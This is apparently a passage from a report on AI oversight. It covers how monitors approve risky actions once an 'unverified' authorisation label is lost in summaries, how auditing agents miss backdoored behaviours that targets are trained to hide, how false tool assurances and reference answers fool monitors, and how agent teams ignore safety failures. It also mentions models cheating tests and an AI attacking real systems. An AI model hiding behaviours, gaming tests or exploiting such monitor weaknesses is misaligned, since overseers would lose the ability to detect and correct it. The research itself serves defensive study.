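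| Version | What the note contains about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing |
| Marked unverified | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Status missing | "this action is authorized" |
| Marked verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

Eleven models served as monitors. For the nine open models, the approval rate is the average probability the model assigned to approving. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, it is the share of approvals in five sampled answers per request.

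| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Status missing | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 49% | 88% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
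| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Approval of the 40 risky actions, rounded.*

The first five monitors clearly responded to the label. When it was missing, Llama's approval rate rose from 5% to 60% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%, almost exactly the rates for claims marked as verified. These monitors behaved as if v in the formula above were 1.

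For four of these five monitors, part of the jump comes from removing the label, which had made them stricter than they were when the note made no claim. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the actions when nobody mentioned authorisation. About three-quarters of its increase comes from removing the label, and the rest from the added credibility of a bare claim. For Llama, the bare claim accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

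The "UNVERIFIED" label had less effect on the other six monitors. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost nothing when there was no claim and almost everything when there was one, even if the claim was labeled "UNVERIFIED", so preserving the label does not help with a monitor like this.

Removing the label also removed the words "Planner-Agent asserts that", so Hu tried other wordings on three of the monitors. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero in all three. Naming the source without saying whether the claim had been verified was much less effective. When the note called the authorisation "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the time, compared with 16% for "UNVERIFIED" in the same test. Attributing a claim to the developer in an audit report may therefore not be enough to make an AI reader treat it as unchecked.

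Hu also used requests written by other researchers. Adding a supervisor's report that the action was authorised raised average approval from 16% to 30% on 754 harmful prompts, and from 53% to 74% on 250 unsafe actions by AI agents. Marking the report as unverified roughly halved both increases.

These decisions were artificial because the monitors had to approve or refuse and couldn't ask anyone to confirm the authorisation, whereas a sensible reviewer would ask. The open models in the main test had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026, and no people took part. The label also reduced Llama's approval rate on 16 routine, harmless requests from 70% to 40%.

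### One note in a pipeline

A claim can lose its unverified status without anyone removing it deliberately. Hu had five models summarise notes marked as unverified and five models compress such notes for storage in an agent's memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether a reader could still tell that the claim was unverified. The status was missing from 10–13% of the summaries, depending on the judge, and from 36–90% of the memory notes, depending on the model that wrote them.

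The figure for summaries is an average over very different models. The smallest summarizer lost the status in five to seven of its 12 summaries, Mistral-7B in one, and the other three in none. Llama, one of those three, still lost the status in 90% of its memory notes, so the kind of text a model writes seems to matter at least as much as the model. The measured rate also depends on the judge, since GPT-4o-mini classified 75% of the same summaries as having lost the status.

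Informal warnings may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos removed more conversational hedges than they added formal ones.

Hu then connected the steps. A small summarizer rewrote the original note, a second model compressed the result for memory, and a monitor decided. For the contractor's request, the steps might look like this. The first text is from Hu's experiment, and the next two are illustrations modelled on outputs from it:

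| Written by | Text | What the next reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" | An agent made the claim and nobody has checked it |
| Summarizer | "Dashboard access for the contractor is authorized. Verification not available." | The access is authorised, though something about verification is missing |
| Memory compressor | "Grant contractor dashboard access, as authorized." | The access is authorised |

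The summarizer put the action first because the next reader needs it, and the compressor dropped a short sentence that seemed to add little. Neither invented anything, but the monitor now has an instruction and a reason to follow it.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, label intact | Risky actions approved, after the pipeline | Safe requests refused, label intact | Safe requests refused, after the pipeline |
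|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the label intact, Qwen2.5-14B refused every request, so it wasn't distinguishing safe requests from risky ones. The pipeline made it less cautious but no better at telling them apart. People running such a system would probably notice that harmless requests were no longer being refused long before they noticed that more risky ones were being approved.

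The lost status label can't explain all of this increase, because the pipeline also made the notes shorter and more assertive. Hu looked closely at 15 risky requests whose notes had lost the status, and 11 of those notes had also omitted the claim of authorisation. The 57% to 81% range therefore fairly measures this pipeline's effect on decisions but overestimates the effect of the missing status alone.

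### Repairs that rely on wording

A better summarizer did not solve the problem. When Hu replaced the small summarizer with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept the wording about verification rose from 0.59 to 0.98. But approval of risky actions fell only from 0.58 to 0.48 with one monitor and from 0.53 to 0.43 with the other, and with so few requests these drops could be due to chance. With the original label in place, approval was at most 0.04.

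Hu's explanation is that the words remained but no longer clearly applied to the claim. A typical summary stated the authorisation as its main point and put "Verification not available" at the end, where it could mean that nobody had checked or only that some document was missing. This is plausible, although Hu inferred it from examples. The memory step may also have caused much of the damage, because the same summarizer raised approval by only about six points in a separate test without that step.

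Putting the label back helped only partly. On the 15 requests whose notes had lost the status, adding a label at the end lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, but the monitors still approved between 41% and 69% of them. Hu could test placing the label directly beside the claim on only four notes, because the other 11 no longer contained the claim. On those four, this placement worked better. With Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, approval was 57% with the label beside the claim and 99% with it at the end.

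One could also leave the notes alone and change how monitors read them. Hu instructed six monitors to count an action as authorised only if someone had explicitly verified the authorisation. Under this rule, a missing status should count as unverified. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B no longer approved more often when the label was missing. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the missing label made an even bigger difference than before, and Llama began refusing many harmless requests whose authorisation was marked as verified.

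Asking the summarizer to preserve the source and status of each claim had similarly mixed results. It removed the effect for Llama and Mistral but only reduced it for the Qwen models. Such an instruction can work for some models, but an organisation would have to test it on the models it uses and retest it whenever it replaces one.

### Carrying the status as data

Hu concludes that the status should travel separately from the prose, as structured data attached to the claim, and that the monitor should read it directly before approving anything. Hu did not build or test such a system. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) gives a concrete picture of what the data could look like. It wraps every claim that passes between agents in four labelled fields. Anthropic's early explanation of its cybersecurity incidents might have looked like this:

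| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated |
| Source | Claude's own written reasoning |
| Verification status | Untested |
| Confidence grade | Low |
| Handling instruction | Treat as a hypothesis to test |

Hu did test one small part of the idea, by giving the same status to a summarizer as ordinary prose, as a field in JSON (a common format for structured data) or as tags in brackets. Two AI judges then assessed whether the status was still attached to the claim after one summary:

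| Summarizer | Prose | JSON field | Bracketed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23–35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20–25% | 85–88% | 35–42% |

*Share of 40 summaries that preserved the status. Ranges show the two judges' figures.*

The format that worked best for one model worked worst, or nearly worst, for the other. A field is therefore no safer than a sentence if a language model can rewrite it. A more promising design has ordinary software copy the field between steps, so that the models can read it but can't rephrase it.

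In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested structured records over a longer chain. They took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and passed each one through five steps, each done by a small open model. At every step, the model had to write a "concise verified summary", although nobody verified anything. When the models received only text, 63% of claims kept their original meaning to the end if the same model did all five steps, and 31% if five different models did. When each claim came with fields for its support status, source, evidence and history, these figures rose to 97% and 96%.

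The improvement is large, but its cause is unclear. Cao and Dou did not test the fields separately, and asking for a filled-in form may simply encourage a model to copy. The fields were also less stable than the claims. In the chain of five different models, the fourth preserved all the fields in only 65% of its outputs. The fifth scored 99.9%, but this shows only that it copied what it received, not that the record had survived the earlier steps. Cao and Dou also didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

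Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on answers in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Teams of six AI agents wrote claims into a shared memory, and another model answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held a false claim and no competing true one, the model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases. The rate was 97% for Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than any of Hu's monitors. Because the model had no other information, this is little evidence that it is gullible, but it does mean that the accuracy of its answers depends heavily on which claims are allowed into the memory.

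One rule for that decision admitted a claim only if a structured field for source type marked the source as authoritative and nothing contradicted the claim. The rate of false answers fell to between 6% and 9%, compared with 22% to 47% under other rules that still let the model answer. But the rule also kept out more than half of the true claims. When the field wrongly described the source of a false claim as an official register, the model gave the false answer 70% of the time. A reader who trusts the field will also accept its errors, and a wrong "verified" may do more harm than a missing status.

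Some proposals link the field to evidence to make it harder to get wrong. The memory system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires every stored claim to point to the exact passage that supports it. It answered questions about long conversations better than earlier systems did, which suggests that keeping such links doesn't have to make a memory less useful. However, Jin and colleagues did not test whether a claim's verification status survives.

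*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a rule for claims that seem to have several sources. Two records count as independent support only if they don't trace back to a common origin, so three reports that quote the same tool would count as one. In a test, their software blocked all 19 unsupported statements and allowed all five legitimate ones. But they wrote the 24 cases by hand to check that the software follows its rules, and the test used no language model.

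*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes that trust in a claim should never exceed the reliability of the weakest verified step behind it, unless independent evidence supports the claim. This limit is sensible but often too generous. In the earlier example of three interpreters in series, it would allow 80% trust, but the chain catches only about 65% of problems if the interpreters' misses are unrelated.

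A field with only "verified" and "unverified" would also be too crude for most audit findings. For the 26% test-awareness figure, Anthropic's researchers could check the grading model but not the verbalizer, so marking the figure "verified" would be accurate for only one of those steps. The field would have to record which step someone checked, who checked it and what they compared it with.

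## When an AI auditor relies on its tools

Often an AI auditor checks a claim, using tools to examine the target model. Even if every tool works well, the audit can fail because the auditor overlooks useful output, follows a false lead or accepts a result it could easily have checked.

### Audits with known answers

Researchers can measure these failures only if they know what the auditor should have found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The four combinations for each behaviour gave 56 target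 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 setups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit counted as a success if another model judged that at least one guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each setup 16 times on every target, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

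| Addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Generating user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of another auditor's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

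The summaries came from Petri, an AI auditor that had already held about 318 conversations with each target. A model had scored and summarised these conversations, and the agent could read the summaries of the 50 rated most concerning or bizarre. The agent could also open the full transcripts. It had more evidence than chat alone provided, yet its success rate fell by almost five points.

That average combines much larger changes in opposite directions. With the summaries, the agent identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. An auditor's overall sensitivity can therefore stay nearly the same while the problems it misses change substantially.

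In text completion, the auditor gives the target raw text without chat formatting, and the target continues it. A model that has learned to hide something in conversation may reveal it in its continuation. The technique made no difference when the auditor had to write the texts itself, but it was the best tool in the study when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied texts and returned all the continuations.

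Even the 58% figure is generous, because a real report with one correct suspicion and nine false ones would be of little use to its reader. The tools also helped little with the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and undergone the stricter training against confessing. On those models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

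### Why useful output doesn't become a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a model a tool's output and asked it to guess the behaviour, or asked a grader who knew the behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because evidence for a behaviour is much easier to recognise if one already knows about the behaviour. They give three explanations for the rest.

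Agents often underused the tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill a response by writing its opening words, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. The helper model solved much of this problem by producing varied inputs without relying on the agent's initiative.

*Noise* also diverted agents from searches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these audits, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so its summaries drew attention to dangers these targets didn't pose.

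Honesty steering caused a similar problem. It adds a direction to the target's activations to try to make its responses more honest. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating these confessions.

In other audits, the agent had the right evidence but never formed the right hypothesis. One target became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They may have done so because sycophancy is a familiar problem in AI models.

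The summaries in this case preserved the evidence well, but the agent lost information when it interpreted them. The mistake could also mislead later readers. Someone who read a report of sycophancy might test whether the model agrees with false statements, find that it doesn't, and dismiss the original observation as a false alarm.

Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into labelled features, found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. In response, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tested for this kind of cheating.

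Tools that read activations helped with some targets. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one version of these models, the agent found the bias in one of 16 audits with chat alone, in eight with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The sparse autoencoder's features suggested a topic, and the agent asked the target about it until the bias became clear.

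A stronger auditor might use its tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But in November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, reported that activation oracles and similar tools still gave auditing agents no clear gains. It is also unclear whether these results apply to problems that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that measurements on planted behaviours can vary a lot with how researchers trained the target.

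### Tools that help with one bias and hurt with another

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested auditors on a more realistic type of problem. They trained copies of a small open model to show one of three biases when answering medical exam questions:

- diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis
- choosing aggressive treatment for young patients
- choosing low doses for Asian patients

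They then had an AI auditor investigate the 163 models that showed their bias reliably. The auditor began with ten of the target model's answers and could question it for up to 15 turns. It worked either from the target's responses alone or with the addition of one of three tools that read or altered the target's activations. Another model scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

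All three tools improved the scores for the racial bias. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the score by only 0.21 points on average, but in one case the auditor's average score fell from 3.11 without the tool to 1.00 with it. In an exam question used there, a patient had started taking valproic acid, but the steered target's answer referred to a lithium treatment that the target had made up. The auditor suspected a hidden habit of linking bipolar disorder with lithium and spent one entire run investigating this. It did not test the patient's age in any run.

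The auditor could have noticed the problem, because it also saw the unsteered answer, which didn't mention lithium. A confabulated detail can add a false sentence to a report, and investigating it also takes time that the auditor could have spent finding the real problem.

In one case where a tool helped, the target had chosen the lowest dose for an Asian patient. The tool listed words associated with the target's activations, including "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor cited these words and correctly reported underdosing, and the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

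The written reasoning behind the biased answers used the patient's race 79% of the time but the patient's age only 9%. So the tools were most useful for the bias that was already easiest to see, and one of them did harm on the bias where the auditor most needed help. Three biases are too few to establish a rule, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that such tools will reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out.

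The auditors also stopped early. Without tools, they used an average of 3.4 of their 15 turns, although their instructions encouraged them to use most or all of them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which studied AI agents in six kinds of operational work, likewise attributes many of the agents' failures to incomplete investigation or premature action.

### False assurances and false alarms

An auditor that stops early depends heavily on the tool results it already has. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) examined what happens when some of those results are false. They asked AI models whether C or C++ functions (short pieces of a program) contained a security flaw. They used 916 pairs, each containing a function with a real flaw and the same function after programmers had fixed it.

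The models also received notes from a static analyser, which is software that examines code without running it. A note might report that the code checks a number before using it, or that this check is missing. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, changing only the notes or the way the notes were presented. Some notes were true. Others were *false assurances*, which reported a check that flawed code didn't have, or *false alarms*, which reported that fixed code lacked the check its programmers had added. Anyone who read the function could see these notes were wrong. For instance, one false assurance cited a line that contained no check.

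True notes barely helped. Giving a model all of them raised its accuracy by 0.02, and the uncertainty range included zero. To measure the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations in the same functions:

| Model | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes | Fixed functions cleared, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
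| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

*The figures for deepseek-v4-pro come from fewer than 30 functions in each comparison.*

False assurances caused deepseek-chat to miss more flaws, and four of seven other models found 13 to 19 percentage points fewer flaws. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and they made some models better at recognising fixed code.

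Accuracy alone can hide a model's trust in its tools. The last two models in the table called most functions flawed whatever the notes contained, so a false assurance had little chance to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each type of false note moved verdicts in its own direction:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)]

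The first bracket covers functions with a flaw and the second covers fixed functions. If a model follows both kinds of false note equally, A is zero. Before running the seven further models, Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction that A would be positive on average. In those models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 0.11, while false alarms moved them away from "flawed" by 0.06. A averaged 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). One of the seven, kimi-k2.6, flagged nearly every function, and neither kind of false note affected it much.

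The models' answers suggest that this happens because a false alarm identifies a supposedly missing check and where it should be. The auditor looks there, finds the check and rejects the alarm. A false assurance implies that the work is already done, so the auditor moves on. By a simple count of phrases, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. It could therefore recognise most false assurances but usually didn't try during the audit. False assurances were still somewhat harder to disprove, perhaps because the auditor has to establish that a check is absent. Among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the fixed functions but every false assurance in only 36 of the flawed ones.

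This asymmetry matters if an organisation relies on an auditor to catch a tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool wrongly clears 100 flaws. At deepseek-chat's rates, an auditor would usually miss 25 of them, but would miss 36 if it trusted the tool's assurances. The extra 11 misses all occur where the tool has already failed, so multiplying the tool's miss rate by the auditor's usual miss rate would underestimate the share of flaws that both miss.

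Many results in AI oversight are assurances, such as a scan that finds no sign of deception. No one has tested whether auditors treat these assurances the way Liu and Gao's models treated notes about code. It seems likely that they do, since "nothing found" gives an auditor even less to look at than a note that cites a particular line.

Other experiments confirm that agents often accept bad tool output, though how often depends on its source and the kind of tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models by corrupting the results they received from web searches, code execution and other AI agents. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each type of tool and 68% of those from web searches. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there.

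*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, found that agents abandoned correct answers far more often when a false finding was presented as a radiologist's statement than when a tool returned it. The researchers caution that the comparison wasn't clean. If the pattern holds, an AI auditor may be especially likely to trust another auditor's written conclusions.

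Stronger models may not solve the problem. According to *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents simply adopted the output of a specialised prediction tool, and stronger models did so more completely. Stronger models also lost at least as much by deferring, because they could have reached better answers themselves.

### Checking each note separately

The simplest solution would be to instruct the auditor to be careful. Liu and Gao tried several such instructions, and the best reworded each assurance as a claim for the auditor to verify. It raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose between the instructions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, an increase that could easily be due to chance. They had probably picked an instruction that happened to suit the first set.

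Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect on false assurances, even though the line contradicted them. The models didn't use this evidence unless asked to check. Deleting all assurances didn't help either, and it reduced detection by ten points when the notes were true.

A separate checking step worked better:

1. The model receives the function and the notes, with no request to look for flaws.
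2. For each note, it quotes the code that settles the matter and marks the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
3. In a new request, the model audits the function. It sees the confirmed notes, the unclear ones with a warning, and a separate list of notes that the code contradicts.

Liu and Gao chose this method using one set of functions, fixed their predictions, and then ran it once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141. Qwen-plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84%, but this could be due to chance, and it found slightly fewer flaws when the notes were true. The method looks promising for deepseek-chat but has not been shown to work for other models.

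The separate step probably works because the model doesn't have to reach a verdict while it checks the notes, so it can't use an assurance as a reason to move on. Showing the auditor the refutations also helps. In the earlier development tests, detection rose by 13 points when the auditor saw the refuted notes listed as false, but by only six when they were removed without comment.

The method bases each note's verification status on an actual check rather than on a label from the note's writer. But it requires an extra request for every audit and misses some errors. When Liu and Gao tested the checking step by itself, deepseek-chat confirmed 10% of the false assurances and marked another 14% as unclear.

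This kind of checking needs a source, such as code or a transcript, that can show whether a claim is true. There is no such source for a verbalizer's claims about a model's intentions.

### When the monitor already knows the answer

Reliable information can also make an auditor look better than it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI monitors to find errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics problems. Each monitor judged the solutions once without the correct answer and once with it. They told the monitors that the answer they supplied was correct, but warned that a correct result doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

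They scored the monitors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. With the answer, the mean score rose from 0.637 to 0.796, which looks like a large improvement in checking reasoning. But the effect was very different for different solutions:

| Type of solution | Number | Change in share flagged when monitors had the answer |
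|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | Up 30 points |
| Correct answer, error in the reasoning | 24 | Down 8 points (95% interval: down 20 to up 3) |
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 130 | Down about 10 points |

A monitor could tell that a solution with a wrong answer contained an error by comparing answers, without reading the steps. This comparison couldn't reveal faulty reasoning behind a right answer, and the monitors became no better at finding such reasoning.

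A program that compared only the final answers would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, or 77.6%, and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888, higher than the monitors' average, even though it would miss every flawed solution that reached a correct answer.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same but changed the answer that seven of the monitors were told was correct. If a solution had a wrong answer, they presented that answer as correct. The share of these solutions that monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor with no answer had found the exact step with the first error. When given the false answer, the same monitor passed the solution in 55% of those cases.

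False answers could also make monitors invent errors. When the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct for 50 sound solutions, the share that monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a specific step in the middle of the reasoning, where the researchers had found no mistake. An overseer who read such a detailed criticism would have no reason to suspect that it came from a mismatched answer.

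More capable monitors were just as vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when it had a false reference answer that matched the solution's. Reference answers can be wrong without deliberate deception. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

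Asking a monitor to commit to a verdict before it sees the answer is not a complete solution. Monitors that committed first and then saw the correct answer withdrew valid objections to faulty reasoning about 19 points more often than monitors that only had a chance to reconsider.

A monitor can reasonably use a reliable answer as evidence, and it will catch more wrong results if it does. But overseers often worry most about a model reaching an acceptable result in an unacceptable way, such as by cheating on a test. A monitor's score with the answer available is a poor measure of how well it would catch this. The evidence on these cases is thin, because the study had only 24 of them, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. The errors were also honest mistakes, not attempts to fool a monitor.

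### When several agents share the work

Replacing an auditor that checks too little with a team may not help. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that dividing a task among agents can lead to less checking. Their agents built software rather than auditing a model, but a large audit could easily be divided the same way.

In their clearest example, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Sometimes a single agent did the whole task, and other times a manager divided it among eight coding agents who couldn't message each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same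 model.

The teams' programs missed many more sepsis cases with three of the five models. The share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was at most about five points with the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to *diffusion of responsibility*. An agent responsible for one part of the program was less likely to run the whole program on real patient records, so it often didn't see the missed cases. When it did, it was less likely to fix them and more likely to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to someone else. Staying within an assigned task is normally good behaviour, but here nobody had been assigned the overall result.

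They pooled the results from all five models and compared several arrangements with the ordinary team. They also estimated how much of each improvement was associated with three behaviours: testing the whole program, discovering the harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain linked to the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
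| Group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The *safety lead* was one of the eight coding agents. It was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The *safety document* stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making each agent's decisions more cautious without leading to more tests.

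Requiring reviewers to approve each agent's work didn't consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't consistently help either. These results suggest that a team of AI auditors needs one member who tests the overall conclusion and can reopen anyone's work, in addition to reviewers who approve each part.

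The case for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis task. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, and the same three behaviours were linked to only 16% of the gap between single agents and teams. Adding a safety lead alone gained less than two points, and combining the lead with the safety document gained about nine, compared with 12 for a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed whether agents tested and fixed their programs, so the percentages in the last column don't prove what caused the gains. All the models were versions of Claude.

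## When a person relies on the auditor

Whether an audit uses one AI auditor or several, somebody eventually has to decide what to do about the findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent flags possible problems in a conversation with the target model, a person confirms or dismisses each flag, and another agent drafts a report for the person to edit. The system includes a person because AI can be unreliable at judging whether a flagged statement is really a problem, but this works only if people notice when the AI is wrong.

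### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Research on automation separates two kinds of mistake. As Liu and Gao explain, people make *errors of commission* when they follow incorrect advice, such as when the AI agent flags a harmless joke as a threat and the person confirms it. They make *errors of omission* when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag, such as a real threat that the agent passed over.

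Neither mistake proves that the person trusted the aid too much. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and its reader, working alone, would be right 75% of the time. If the reader can't tell when the aid is wrong, they do best by accepting every answer, so their trust is justified even though one answer in ten will be wrong. *Over-reliance* means accepting an aid's wrong output when one would have done better without the aid. It can result from *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated aid's output over contrary information or one's own checking.

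To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know how people would have answered without the aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, participants first gave an estimate on their own. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone with a correct estimate changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI prediction.

Errors of omission matter most when a report lists no problems. Like a false assurance about code, such a report gives its reader nothing specific to check. The developer would probably object to a false accusation, but has no reason to dispute a clean report.

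Experience won't necessarily teach the reader to be careful either. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 have a serious problem and an auditor catches only half of them, with no false alarms. The auditor issues 990 clean reports, and 980 of them (99%) are right. A reader who kept track of this might reasonably conclude that the auditor was excellent, even though an auditor who cleared every model without opening a transcript would be right 98% of the time.

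*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment that planted faults in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. People may therefore be no worse at noticing omissions than errors, but these physicians missed most faults of both types. They also knew roughly what such a message should contain, whereas someone reading an audit of a new model may have little idea what a complete report would include.

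A narrow question can lead an AI model to leave important findings out of its report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four AI models on 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a more dangerous finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the dangerous finding in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. An executive who asks an AI auditor whether a model flatters its users might likewise get an accurate answer that omits the model's attempt at sabotage.

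Shin adds that people pay less attention to a source they trust, so both the model and the reader can miss a danger because their focus is too narrow. In a trial with 24 scenarios, a second AI with an open-ended brief restored every omitted finding. The scenarios were artificial and each had one clear danger, so omissions in a real audit would probably be harder to recover.

### The DeepMind fact-checking experiments

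How an AI's findings are presented affects how well people judge them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

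The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote.

This makes it possible to combine the two, using the workers' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638, where it was right about 92.4% of the time:

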